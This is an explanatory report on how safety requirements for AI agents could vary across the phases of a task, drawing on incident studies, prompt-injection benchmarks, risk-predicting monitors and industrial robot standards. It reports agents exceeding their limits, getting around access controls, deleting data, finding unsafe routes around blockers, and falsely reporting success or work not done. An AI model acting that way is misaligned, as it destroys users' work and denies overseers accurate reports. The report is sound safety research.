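# Safety requirements that change across the phases of an agentic task

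## The phases of an agentic task and the requirements that can vary

An AI agent is a language model, or a robot directed by one, that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal. Agents fix software, run servers, process refunds and operate machines, and a single task can take dozens of steps. Some steps can do much more damage than others. Reading the wrong file usually wastes a little time, but deleting the wrong file may destroy somebody's work. Some safety requirements could therefore be phase-dependent, meaning that they tighten, loosen or change as a task progresses, while constant requirements stay the same throughout. Whether a requirement should be phase-dependent or constant depends on what the agent is doing to the world at each point and on whether anyone else can tell.

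Suppose a software company keeps a staging database, a copy of its main database on which developers try out changes before customers see them. The developers have moved to a newer copy, so an administrator tells an agent to retire the old one. The agent inspects the system to learn what the database holds and which programs connect to it, then deletes the database. It asks a second agent, which manages the company's configuration files, to remove the old database's address from them. Finally, the first agent removes the temporary files it made and reports to the administrator.

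### The agent's loop and the harness

An agent works in a loop of observing, choosing and acting. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes how the model evaluates the request, calls tools, receives the results and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a file search, a database query or a command that sends an email.

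*Look Before You Leap* (2026) puts the loop into symbols. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$. Its history is the list of observations and actions so far, $H_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$. A policy $\pi$, which in practice is the language model, then draws the next action given that history and the goal $g$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t, g)$$

The formula does not distinguish between phases. The model makes the same kind of choice when it lists the tables of a database as when it deletes them. Any difference in caution has to come from the history, the goal, or something outside the model.

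The harness is the software outside the model that runs its tool calls, holds its permissions and manages its context, the text the model can see at a given moment. The model only proposes a tool call; the harness carries it out or refuses. A constraint (a stated limit on what the agent may do) that exists only as text in the context works only while the text is still there and the model follows it. When a long task overflows the context, the harness performs compaction, replacing the history with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost during compaction. The administrator's instruction, "ask me before you delete anything", could disappear between the inspection and the deletion. A gate avoids this weakness because it is a check outside the model that must pass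 before an action or a transition takes effect. For such reasons, *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a property of a harness and a model together.

### Four phases

The staging task has four phases: exploring, executing, handing off, and wrapping up. While exploring, the agent gathers information without changing anything outside itself. While executing, it changes something outside itself to reach the goal. When handing off, it gives part of the work to another agent or a person, who will act on whatever it passed along, including any mistakes. When wrapping up, it clears away what the work left behind, gives up access it no longer needs, and reports on the task. A transition is the point at which the agent moves from one phase to another.

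The line between exploring and executing follows the distinction that *Revisable by Design* (2026) draws between an agent's epistemic state and its world state. The epistemic state is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, and cutting back the context always restores an earlier version of it. The world state is the changes that the agent's actions have made to its surroundings, which may be only partly reversible, depending on the action.

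An agent's announcements are an unreliable guide to which phase it is in. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls the mismatch between a declared plan and its execution the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". Tool names can mislead as well. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, examined how far people can reverse the effects of agents' tool calls. They point out that a database query beginning with SELECT, the keyword for reading, is not necessarily read-only, because the functions inside the query and the server's own behaviour matter too. In the same study, an AI assistant proposed the label "no effect" for a browser search tool, overlooking the tool's option to write its output to a file. An agent that announces a quick check but runs a query that alters a table is in the execution phase.

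Agents also move back and forth between phases. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,000 runs in which two coding agents, each paired with four models of that period, tried to fix real software issues. It divided the work into finding the fault, patching it and validating the patch. A single pass would produce a sequence of three phases, but the average sequence was 8.39 long and the longest reached 188. Some of this was floundering, since agents repeated steps and backtracked more on issues they failed to resolve. But the stronger models also moved back and forth in successful runs, because they gathered more context and tested more, so an agent that returns to an earlier phase has not necessarily gone wrong. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) shows the same mixing within one run, where the agent used the same command to locate a bug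 before the edit and to validate the repair after it.

Researchers also divide tasks differently. Anthropic lists gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that these "blend together". *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses four stages for coding agents, while Zhou and colleagues sort evidence of unsafe behaviour under seven checkpoints that an agent may revisit in any order. Several of these schemes have a separate stage for verification. Phases defined by their effects do not need one, because a check that only reads counts as exploration whenever it happens. The two coding schemes have no separate stage for handing off, presumably because a single agent did most of the work. No single division is correct, and the four phases are useful only if different harms arise in them and different rules address those harms.

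### Reversibility, blast radius and the commit point

Reversibility is how fully, and at what cost, someone can undo an action's effects. A badly painted wall costs an afternoon and another tin of paint. An old tree, once felled, takes a lifetime to replace. The property comes in degrees, and *POLAR* (2026), a system that screens agents' tool calls, accordingly computes a graded score for each action. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes with a default policy for each, and variants of the staging task contain a step for every class:

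| Class | Criterion | Default policy | Step in the staging task |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act | List the tables |
| R1, restorable | A full record exists, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit a private settings file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget | Create a scratch table that the agent can drop later |
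| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Revoke a login that other programs use |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Delete the database without a backup |

Assigning the labels requires judgement. When Sufi reviewed the pair's draft register of tools with an AI assistant's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery.

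Blast radius is how many people, systems or records a mistaken action can affect. Closing the water valve under a street affects many more people than closing one kitchen tap, though either can be reopened in seconds. A large blast radius is therefore a separate problem from poor reversibility, and the worst actions have both. In a test case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instruction was to make an archival copy of one file and then permanently delete everything in a documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this without asking for confirmation, deleted the archive it had just made as well, and reported success.

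The commit point is the step after which nobody can easily undo an effect on the world, such as dropping a letter into a postbox. In software, this point is often hard to see. In the experiments of Waghmare and Sufi, a database tool made each update permanent before it returned a result, so the standard rollback command, issued afterwards, could not undo it. Restoring values saved beforehand did work, provided that nobody had altered the same row in the meantime. A delayed undo can also cause harm. When the experimenters created a table, let another user add a row and then dropped the table, the database looked exactly as it had at the start, but the other user's row was gone. Effects that leave the system are even harder to undo. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that agents save a snapshot before any destructive action, but a snapshot cannot bring back a sent email, and the paper also calls for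 human approval of irreversible external actions.

### What "more caution" can mean

A company that wants its agent to be more careful before the commit point could be asking for four different things.

Narrower permissions limit what the agent can do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends tool access that is narrow, temporary, auditable and revocable. The staging agent might start with a read-only login and, after the inspection, receive one that can delete only this database. Such limits hold even if the agent's judgement fails, but they also block useful work when they are set in the wrong place.

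Requiring more evidence before acting means the agent must first establish certain facts, for example that no program has connected to the database for a month. This makes a mistake less likely but doesn't reduce the damage one would do.

When an action requires approval, someone other than the agent decides whether it goes ahead. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that finds a company is overspending on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to agree before the agent cancels any. The approver needs to know what they are agreeing to, and the *Lifecycle* survey recommends a request that specifies the email, its recipients and the attachment rather than just "continue?".

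A slower pace leaves time for someone to notice an error. The agent could switch the database off, wait a week for complaints, and only then delete it.

These measures can conflict. Each extra approval request takes up a person's attention, and a reviewer who has answered fifty may not read the next one closely. Stopping can also be risky. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic compares the agent to a surgeon, who should decline a worrying operation beforehand rather than stop halfway through, because an incomplete action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. If the agent stops during the inspection, the company loses some time, but if it stops after deleting the database and before anyone has updated the configuration, programs may keep trying to reach a database that no longer exists.

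### What should stay the same

The same constitution lists behaviours that do not depend on the stage of a task. Claude should stay within the limits its principals (the people and organisations it works for) have approved, should not deceive them, and should behave the same whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. It is hard to think of a phase in which relaxing any of these would help. For example, a false statement during exploration can lead to a bad decision about what to delete, and one in the final report can hide the damage.

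An agent's permissions and approvals can change between phases, but its duty to stay within the user's grant does not. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines these terms. Authority is the whole scope of resources a party may access and effects it may produce. A permission allows one specific operation. A grant delegates part of a user's authority to the agent under stated conditions, and an approval is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive step or widens the grant. Zhou and Zhang add that completing a task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority. If the staging agent finished its task using an administrator's password it happened to find in a file, it would still have broken the rule.

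### Three bases for setting caution

One way to vary caution is to set it by phase. Claude Code's plan mode lets the agent explore and propose a plan but not edit source files, which amounts to a permission rule for a single phase. *Soteria* (2026) ties the available actions to the agent's current position in a plan. In one worked example, a cancellation task, the model tried to skip a required check, and the system blocked the call and returned a list of the actions the model could take. Such rules are simple to state in advance, but they depend on how well the boundary between phases is defined, and agents cross that boundary many times in a run.

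Developers can instead set the level of caution for each action. The R0 to R4 policies do this, and so does a classifier that Anthropic uses in place of a human approver, which judges each action before it runs. The argument for this approach is that few actions seem dangerous, so equal caution at every step would apply almost entirely to steps that people can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's customers appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls, and a model did the classifying.

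A run can go wrong even when each action in it looks acceptable, and blocking unsafe actions is not enough to ensure that the agent completes its task safely and correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from one study of agents that handle transactions, so it may not apply to other work.

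The remaining basis is the risk that has built up so far. Reading a customer table is harmless on its own, and so is sending a message, but an agent that has read the table can leak it in its next message. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that treats any call able to send data out as irreversible once the session has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks and looked at 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The guard would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have raised the number of approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904. All 11 additional catches depended on counting a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and no agent ran under the guard, so the result is better evidence for the idea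 than for the size of its benefit.

These bases can lead to different assessments of the last step in the staging task, removing temporary files. The step is routine cleanup when judged by phase. As a single action, it is a deletion, which is irreversible if one of the files is the only surviving export of the database. In terms of accumulated risk, it comes when the company has the least left to recover from, after the original is gone and a second agent has started changing the configuration.

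## When harm arises during a task

Setting caution by phase makes sense only if harm is more frequent or more serious in some phases than in others. The ideal evidence would be a large collection of traces (records of agents' actions and their results) from ordinary work, with each step labeled by phase and by whether it did damage. The evidence below is less direct. It comes from users' incident reports, benchmarks in which researchers attack or pressure the agent, and statistical models that predict a violation from the agent's earlier actions.

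### What users report

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues, which are reports that developers post on GitHub, from the project pages of 13 AI coding tools and models, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues to keep, leaving 789. The first author and two annotators read those and removed installation errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and bugs that had done no operational harm. That left 547 confirmed incidents, all from ordinary use rather than attacks.

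To sort the incidents, the first author drafted categories from earlier research and 118 of the issues. The two annotators learned the scheme on 100 issues, then independently coded trial batches of 30 and 39. Their agreement with the first author, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.93 and 1.00. This suggests that different people read the reports in the same way. However, each report is still one user's account, and many omit the prompt that led to the incident.

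The most common failure was breaking an explicit instruction or limit, which happened in 221 incidents. The agent destroyed code, data or system files in 134 incidents, got around an access control in 100, and lost track of the state of the project or of rules set earlier in the session in 89. These counts overlap because an incident could receive several labels. Many reports also describe agents claiming to have done work they had not done.

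The annotators rated severity from 1 to 5. They rated 150 incidents "critical", the top level, for immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 "high", for damage that took extensive manual work to repair. Together these make up nearly 60% of the 547 incidents. In one critical case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and replaced them with 555 lines that did not work.

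Over 65% of the incidents happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Documentation accounted for 46 incidents and optimisation for 18. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that permissions should depend on the task, with tighter limits for bug fixing and configuration.

However, the study classifies incidents by type of task, not by phase. A bug fix usually includes exploring, executing and wrapping up, so an incident during a bug fix could have happened in any of these phases. In one incident, a developer asked an agent to find out why a web service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, found some in a settings file and put them into a request, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. The search was exploration, but sending the request was execution, even though the agent was still trying to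 find out what was wrong.

Coding the phase would also require choosing between the phase where the mistake was made and the phase where the damage appeared. Another developer asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent did not check the size of the data, the price tiers or what already existed, and it created a database costing $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400. The damage came from an action in the execution phase, but the mistake was a failure to explore. A rule that only checked whether the agent was allowed to create a database would have permitted the action.

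### The missing denominator

Incident counts show where reported failures are common. Estimating how likely failure is also requires knowing how often agents did the same kind of work without an incident. Developers may use coding agents mostly to fix bugs, in which case bug fixing would top the list even if it were quite safe. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate the probability of failure for each task, but they also describe read-only tasks as "comparatively safe", which would require that estimate.

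The same problem would arise if somebody recoded the incidents by phase. For a phase $p$, let $N_p$ be the number of steps that agents take in it, $r_p$ the probability that a step causes harm, and $q_p$ the probability that someone notices the harm and reports it. The expected number of reports is then

$$E[I_p] = N_p \, r_p \, q_p$$

A high count can come from any of the three factors. The following numbers are invented, and they assume for now that people report every incident ($q_p = 1$):

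| Phase | Steps | Incidents | Incidents per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 700,000 | 70 | 1 |
| Executing | 200,000 | 60 | 3 |
| Handing off | 50,000 | 30 | 6 |
| Wrapping up | 50,000 | 40 | 8 |

Exploring has the most incidents despite having the lowest rate per step, because agents spend most of their steps on it. The difference between count and rate matters when a company decides where to put its checks. If a person had to approve every exploring step, they would answer 10,000 requests for each incident they had a chance to stop, compared with 1,250 in the wrapping-up phase.

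Now suppose that people report half of the incidents during execution but only a tenth of those during exploration, because a missing folder is hard to overlook, while an agent that reads a password file may leave no visible sign. There would be 30 reports about execution and 7 about exploration, even though more incidents occurred during exploration. This is a concern for the GitHub data, since visible and severe failures are more likely to appear in issue trackers.

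The missing denominator affects the severity ratings less, because they compare incidents with other incidents. In bug fixing, 65.1% of reported failures were high or critical, as were 68.4% in setup and configuration. The share was under half for documentation and for optimisation. This is some evidence that failures are worse in work that changes a running system, but it isn't conclusive, because users may have different thresholds for reporting different kinds of failure. For example, a developer whose agent has garbled a paragraph in a manual will probably rewrite it without reporting the failure.

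The counts can also go out of date. Incidents in which an agent lost track of earlier context peaked at 22 in September 2025, then fell every month to 5 in January 2026. The total number of labels per month did not fall steadily over the same period. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that newer models with longer contexts may explain the change, but the reports do not consistently name the model version. If Al Hasan and Biswas are right, a phase rule written to address forgetting in 2025 may be less useful for later models.

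### Harm that spans several parts of a run

Benchmarks, unlike incident reports, record the total number of runs, so researchers can calculate what share were unsafe. For *AgentS4D*, Zhou and colleagues ran 328 test cases on each of 20 harness-model combinations, making 6,560 runs. Of these, 4,461 (68%) were unsafe, meaning that they showed a warning sign chosen in advance, such as protected data in an output file. Blocked attempts could also count as unsafe.

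The researchers then looked for evidence of the unsafe behaviour at seven checkpoints: taking in input, judging its source and authority, planning, using tools, contacting outside services, updating stored information, and delivering the result. They found it at two or more checkpoints in 97.74% of the 4,461 unsafe runs, and at three or more in 86.73%. Taken at face value, this is a reason not to rely on a safeguard that works in only one phase. For instance, a review of the final result could miss the 818 unsafe runs with no evidence at the delivery checkpoint. Of those runs, 810 still completed the task.

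In every case, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, the agent's memory or a tool. The 68% therefore measures how often these attacks worked, not how often agents do harm in ordinary use. The attacks probably affect the spread across checkpoints too. To carry out a planted instruction, an agent has to read it, accept it, plan around it and act on it, so a successful attack will tend to leave evidence in several places.

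The other reason is that the researchers assigned the checkpoints using a set of rules, and nobody validated the result by having people label the runs blind. The rules drew partly on each case's existing labels. Every unsafe run in a case about contaminating stored information had evidence at the checkpoint for updating stored information, and every unsafe run in a case about unauthorised access had evidence at the planning checkpoint. These perfect matches suggest that the mapping partly repeats the case's label. When Zhou and colleagues left out evidence that came only from the labels and dropped generic words about delivery, the share of unsafe runs with evidence at two or more checkpoints fell from 97.74% to 72.32%. The lower figure is still a clear majority, and it is the better one to use.

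### Early and late failures

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) analysed 170 unsafe episodes in detail and found that in 93 of them the agent first behaved unsafely within its first two turns. The study tested 12 models on 1,072 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, a language model played someone pressing the agent to cross a safety boundary, for example by stressing a deadline.

The 93 failures that began in the first two turns are weak evidence that failures come early, because the episodes lasted at most four turns. If failures had been spread evenly over four turns, about 85 of the 170 would have begun in the first two, and chance alone could easily produce 93. Some episodes also ended before the fourth turn, which would raise the expected number further.

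A follow-up experiment is more informative. Jia and colleagues ran 180 scenarios twice, once with a limit of four turns and once with a limit of ten. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If every turn had carried the same risk, and every episode had used all its turns, an unsafe rate of 43.3% after four turns would imply about 76% after ten:

$$1 - (1 - 0.433)^{10/4} \approx 0.76$$

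The actual increase was much smaller. So either the risk falls after the first few turns, or some agents resist the pressure however long it lasts, or many episodes ended early. It is hard to tell which from the published figures. The unsafe rate did rise a lot with time, from 62.9% to 80.0%, in scenarios designed to test whether errors build up over many steps.

Turn numbers don't correspond to phases either, as one published episode shows. An agent had to review a building permit whose closeout summary incorrectly said that all inspections had passed. In the first turn, the agent read the source records, which showed that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. In the second, it prepared a summary saying that it had found no discrepancy. In the third, it moved the permit to final closeout. In the analysis, the earliest unsafe decision is the permit update, although the agent wrote the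 false summary a turn earlier. Exploration worked in that the agent retrieved the right records, but the agent then failed to use them properly. When that failure began depends on whether one counts the false statement or the change to the permit.

### Predicting a violation from accumulated risk

One harmless action can make the next one dangerous, and neither a turn number nor a checkpoint captures this. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household agent that starts cooking and then leaves the kitchen to collect a parcel. Each action is fine on its own, but together they become more dangerous the longer the stove is unattended.

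The monitoring system ProbGuard reduces each situation to a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often each situation led to each other situation in past runs, and uses the counts to estimate the probability that the current run will stay safe. If the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the system warns the agent or stops it. In simulated household tasks, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while keeping 80.4% of the original task completions. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. In driving simulations, which used conventional driving software rather than a language model, the average time between warning and violation ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful, to 38.66 seconds, depending on the scenario and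 the threshold.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, applied a similar method to agents that handle files, run code and send messages. Their model describes an agent's situation after step $k$ with three values:

$$s_k = (d_k, u_k, r_k)$$

Here $d$ is data exposure, the most sensitive data the agent has seen so far: none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials. The value $u$ is tool power, the most powerful kind of tool it has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network. The value $r$ is whether its actions are fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible. If the next action has the values $(d', u', r')$, the situation becomes

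$$s_{k+1} = (\max(d_k, d'),\ \max(u_k, u'),\ r')$$

Data exposure and tool power can only increase. For example, once an agent has read a password, that exposure cannot be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

An agent might be told to summarise customer feedback and email the summary to a team. It first searches an internal database and stays at the safe level. The level rises to mild when it reads customers' emails, which contain personal details, and stays there when it saves the material to a working file. Sending the email then combines sensitive data, a network tool and an irreversible action, which the rules count as a violation. A check of the last action alone would show only that the agent sent an email as instructed.

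The next part of the model is a Markov chain, which assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probabilities from 2,375 transitions in 285 recorded runs:

| Current level | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
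| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

An agent at the safe level has a 32% chance of moving to mild at the next step, and an agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of moving straight to a violation. The probability of taking exactly that path is

$$0.32 \times 0.13 = 0.0416$$

or about 4%. The only other two-step path from safe to violated goes through the elevated level and adds $0.14 \times 0.07$, about 1%. The total risk within two steps is thus about 5%. For a longer horizon of $h$ steps, one multiplies the matrix by itself $h$ times and reads off the entry for the current level and "violated":

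$$\Pr(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps} \mid \text{level } i) = [P^h]_{i,\text{violated}}$$

Over five steps this gives 46.3% from the mild level but only 29.5% from the critical level, which seems backwards. The explanation is that the table mixes different kinds of task. Agents at the mild level were often about to send a message, while agents at the critical level included many that had powerful access but no reason to send anything. When Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated a separate chain for each category of task, the higher levels did carry the higher risk, and the differences between categories were very large:

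| Task category | Runs with a violation | Risk of violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67%, depending on the level |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Below 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 2 of 67 | Below 5% from any level |

They then built a monitor that looks up the category and the current level and raises an alarm when the predicted risk is too high. On 72 runs held back for testing, it detected 94.7% of the runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised a false alarm on 11.8% of the safe runs.

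### Problems with the prediction

The paper claims that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. This follows from how the chain is built. "Violated" is the only state an agent can't leave, and the chain has no state for having finished the task safely. As long as each level has some route to a violation, the probability of eventually reaching one is 100%, just as anyone who keeps rolling a die will eventually roll a six.

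Adding a way to finish changes the answer a lot. Suppose an agent at the critical level has a 7% chance of a violation at each step, as in the table, and a 10% chance (an invented figure) of finishing safely. The probability that it ever commits a violation is then

$$\frac{0.07}{0.07 + 0.10} \approx 0.41$$

Dhodapkar and Pishori say that the 100% applies only to agents that run forever, and they recommend using the short-horizon figures. But those figures have a milder version of the same problem, since they assume that the agent takes five more steps. The recorded runs averaged 8.3 steps, so many agents would have finished before then.

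Another problem is that the violation labels depend on which tool the agent used, not on what it wrote. If an agent reads sensitive records and then sends an email, the run counts as a violation even if the agent removed every personal detail. The communication tasks included client correspondence and meeting summaries, where the purpose is often to send a message. Some of the 100 violations in 100 runs may therefore be agents doing their job properly, and the paper acknowledges that the rate may be inflated.

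The test also gives no clear evidence that tracking accumulated risk improves on knowing the type of task. The test set kept roughly the same mix of categories and outcomes as the full data, so about 36 of its 38 runs with a violation should have been communication or data-handling tasks, and about 4 of its 34 safe runs should have been data-handling tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent did anything would therefore detect about 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and raise about 4 false alarms in the 34 safe runs (11.8%), the same rates as the monitor.

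The assumption that the next level depends on the current one alone is only roughly true. Predictions of the next level were right 75.3% of the time when they used just the current level, and 83.6% when they also used the two levels before it. But a version of the monitor that also used the previous state got the same scores, as one would expect if the scores depended mostly on the task category.

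The main data all come from one model, Claude Sonnet, working in a simulated environment. The researchers also ran 19 tasks with the smaller Claude Haiku and found similar rates. They suggest the structure of the task matters more than the model. That may be right, but the labelling rules could also produce the similarity, since two models that use the same tools in the same order get the same labels whatever they write.

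Finally, the low risk for system administration seems inconsistent with the incidents on GitHub, where setup and configuration was one of the two most common settings, with 65 instances of destructive operations. Both results could be correct, because the GitHub study has no rates, and a risk below 5% could still produce many incidents if agents do enough of this work. But a simpler explanation is probably that the model mainly measures the risk of data leaks. Only two of its twelve rules lead to a violation, and both require sensitive data and a network tool. An agent that wiped a company's database with a local command could never reach the "violated" level. If it had read only internal data, its risk level would be mild. The labelling also gave every command-line call the same risk rating, so it did not distinguish between listing the files in a folder and deleting them. The model's low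 figures for system administration are therefore weak evidence about the kind of harm that an agent could do while retiring a staging database.

### Phase compared with action and accumulated risk

Phase predicts harm partly by definition. An exploring agent does not change anything outside itself, so destroyed files and broken systems must come from another phase. This is a good reason to restrict deletion and writing during exploration, and it doesn't depend on any statistics. This does not show that an average execution step is more dangerous than an average step in a handoff or during cleanup, which neither the incident study nor the benchmarks measured.

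Phase is a worse guide to where mistakes begin. The overpriced database and the false permit summary both led to harm during execution, but the mistakes were made earlier. A gate before execution can still help in such cases, as long as whoever runs it can see what the agent checked and what it left out. Phase also doesn't account for the type of task. Communication and system administration tasks both involve exploring and executing, yet the measured violation rate was 100% for communication and about 4% for system administration. Even if the labelling exaggerates this gap, a rule based only on phase would treat both types of task the same way.

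The comparison with judging each action separately is unfair to that method. Dhodapkar and Pishori had a language model judge each step without any memory of earlier steps, and it detected 52.6% of the violations with false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised detection to 57.9% and false alarms to 47.1%. But the definition of a violation depended on the agent's history, so a judge without that history was at a disadvantage. The scoring could also have counted a miss when the judge read an email, found nothing private in it and rightly let it pass.

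The best predictor probably depends on the harm. To catch a data leak, a monitor has to keep a record of what the agent has read. Deleting a database without a backup is dangerous whatever the agent did before, so a check on that action alone can catch it. Phase is easier to track than the agent's history or its individual actions, but less precise. A company can use it to decide when to withhold the tools that make these harms possible, but not to distinguish a harmless email from one that leaks data.

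A proper test would count steps and harms by phase within each type of task, using traces from ordinary work. It would have to be large. At the invented rate of one incident per 10,000 exploring steps, researchers would need about 100,000 such steps to expect ten incidents. If runs were as short as those in the SafetyDrift data, that would take more than 12,000 runs for a single phase, and the study had 357 in total.

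## Operating modes and accident records in robotics

Rules that depend on the phase are hard to apply when the boundaries between phases are unclear. Factories largely avoid this problem with industrial robots because the phase is a setting on the machine. When a person turns a key, the robot's permitted speed and the protection around it change together. Robotics also has accident studies that sort injuries by what the person was doing at the time, which the GitHub study could not do.

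### Modes and who can change them

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including the tool on the robot's arm and the fence around it. The American National Standards Institute's summary of the current edition, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists three modes: automatic, manual at reduced speed, and manual at high speed. Maintenance with the power off has separate rules.

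In automatic mode the robot runs its program with nobody directing it, so the rules keep people away. A fence surrounds the robot, and an interlock on the gate stops the robot when the gate is opened. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, guidance from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), adds that all safeguarding devices should be active in this mode and that the operator should never have access to the hazards.

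Somebody teaching the robot a new movement often has to stand beside it, where a fence can't protect them. Manual mode instead limits the robot's speed and requires the programmer to hold an enabling device. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, lists a reduced speed of at most 250 mm per second (about 10 inches) among the mandatory safety functions in the 2025 edition of Part 2. OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, an older chapter that the current guidance replaced, defines an enabling device as a hand-operated control that permits motion only while someone keeps it activated, so the robot stops if the programmer lets go. If the programmer takes half a second to react, a robot moving at 250 mm per second travels 12.5 cm before it starts to brake. At 2 metres per second, it would travel a metre.

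Maintenance usually requires lockout, in which the worker disconnects the power, padlocks the switch and keeps the key so that no colleague can restart the machine by mistake. Some jobs need power, though. For those, OSHA says the robot should be in manual mode and warns that some automatic-mode safeguards may then be inactive.

Changing the mode takes a deliberate act. According to ANSI, the selector should lock in each position, for example with a removable key, and each position should allow only one mode. Access codes can replace the key. In practice, then, only people to whom the employer has given a key or code can switch modes. After someone has opened the gate, the 1986 US standard quoted in *Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990) requires someone to close it and then separately operate the restart control before the robot returns to automatic operation. Otherwise, a colleague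 could start the robot by closing the gate while somebody was still inside.

ISO 10218 also specifies how reliable these protections must be. IBF Solutions gives "performance level d" as the default for the speed limit, the enabling function and the protective stop. At this level, the probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour. A designer can depart from the default, but must carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment.

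### How a slower robot permits closer contact

Some installations have no fence because the person and the robot share the work. Sensors can instead track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. A 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, gives the minimum distance between them, the protective separation distance, as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

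CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of ISO 10218 Part 1, explains that most of this specification's requirements are now in Part 2. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can qualify as collaborative. An arm that is harmless holding a sponge, for example, is dangerous holding a knife.

The first three terms depend on how fast the robot is moving. Let $v_h$ be the person's walking speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $T_r$ the time the system takes to react and $T_s$ the time the robot then takes to stop. If the robot brakes at a constant rate $a$, then

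$$S_h = v_h (T_r + T_s), \qquad S_r = v_r T_r, \qquad S_s = \frac{v_r^2}{2a}, \qquad T_s = \frac{v_r}{a}$$

The example below assumes the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the specification's default when the sensors don't measure the person's speed. The other inputs are invented, with the system reacting in 0.1 seconds and the robot braking at 2 metres per second squared.

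| Term | Meaning | Robot at 1,000 mm/s | Robot at 250 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 960 mm | 360 mm |
| $S_r$ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 100 mm | 25 mm |
| $S_s$ | How far the robot moves while braking | 250 mm | 16 mm |
| $C$ | How far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it | 200 mm | 200 mm |
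| $Z_d$ | Error in the person's measured position | 40 mm | 40 mm |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the robot's measured position | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| $S_p$ | Minimum distance | 1,560 mm | 651 mm |

When the robot moves at a quarter of the speed, the person can work less than half as far away. About two thirds of the reduction comes from $S_h$, because the slower robot stops sooner and the person covers less ground in that time. The last three terms stay the same, as does the distance the person covers during the reaction time. With these inputs, the person and a moving robot must be at least 410 mm apart, however slowly the robot moves. Closer work requires a different method, such as limiting the robot's force so that contact causes no injury.

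### Deaths and injuries by activity

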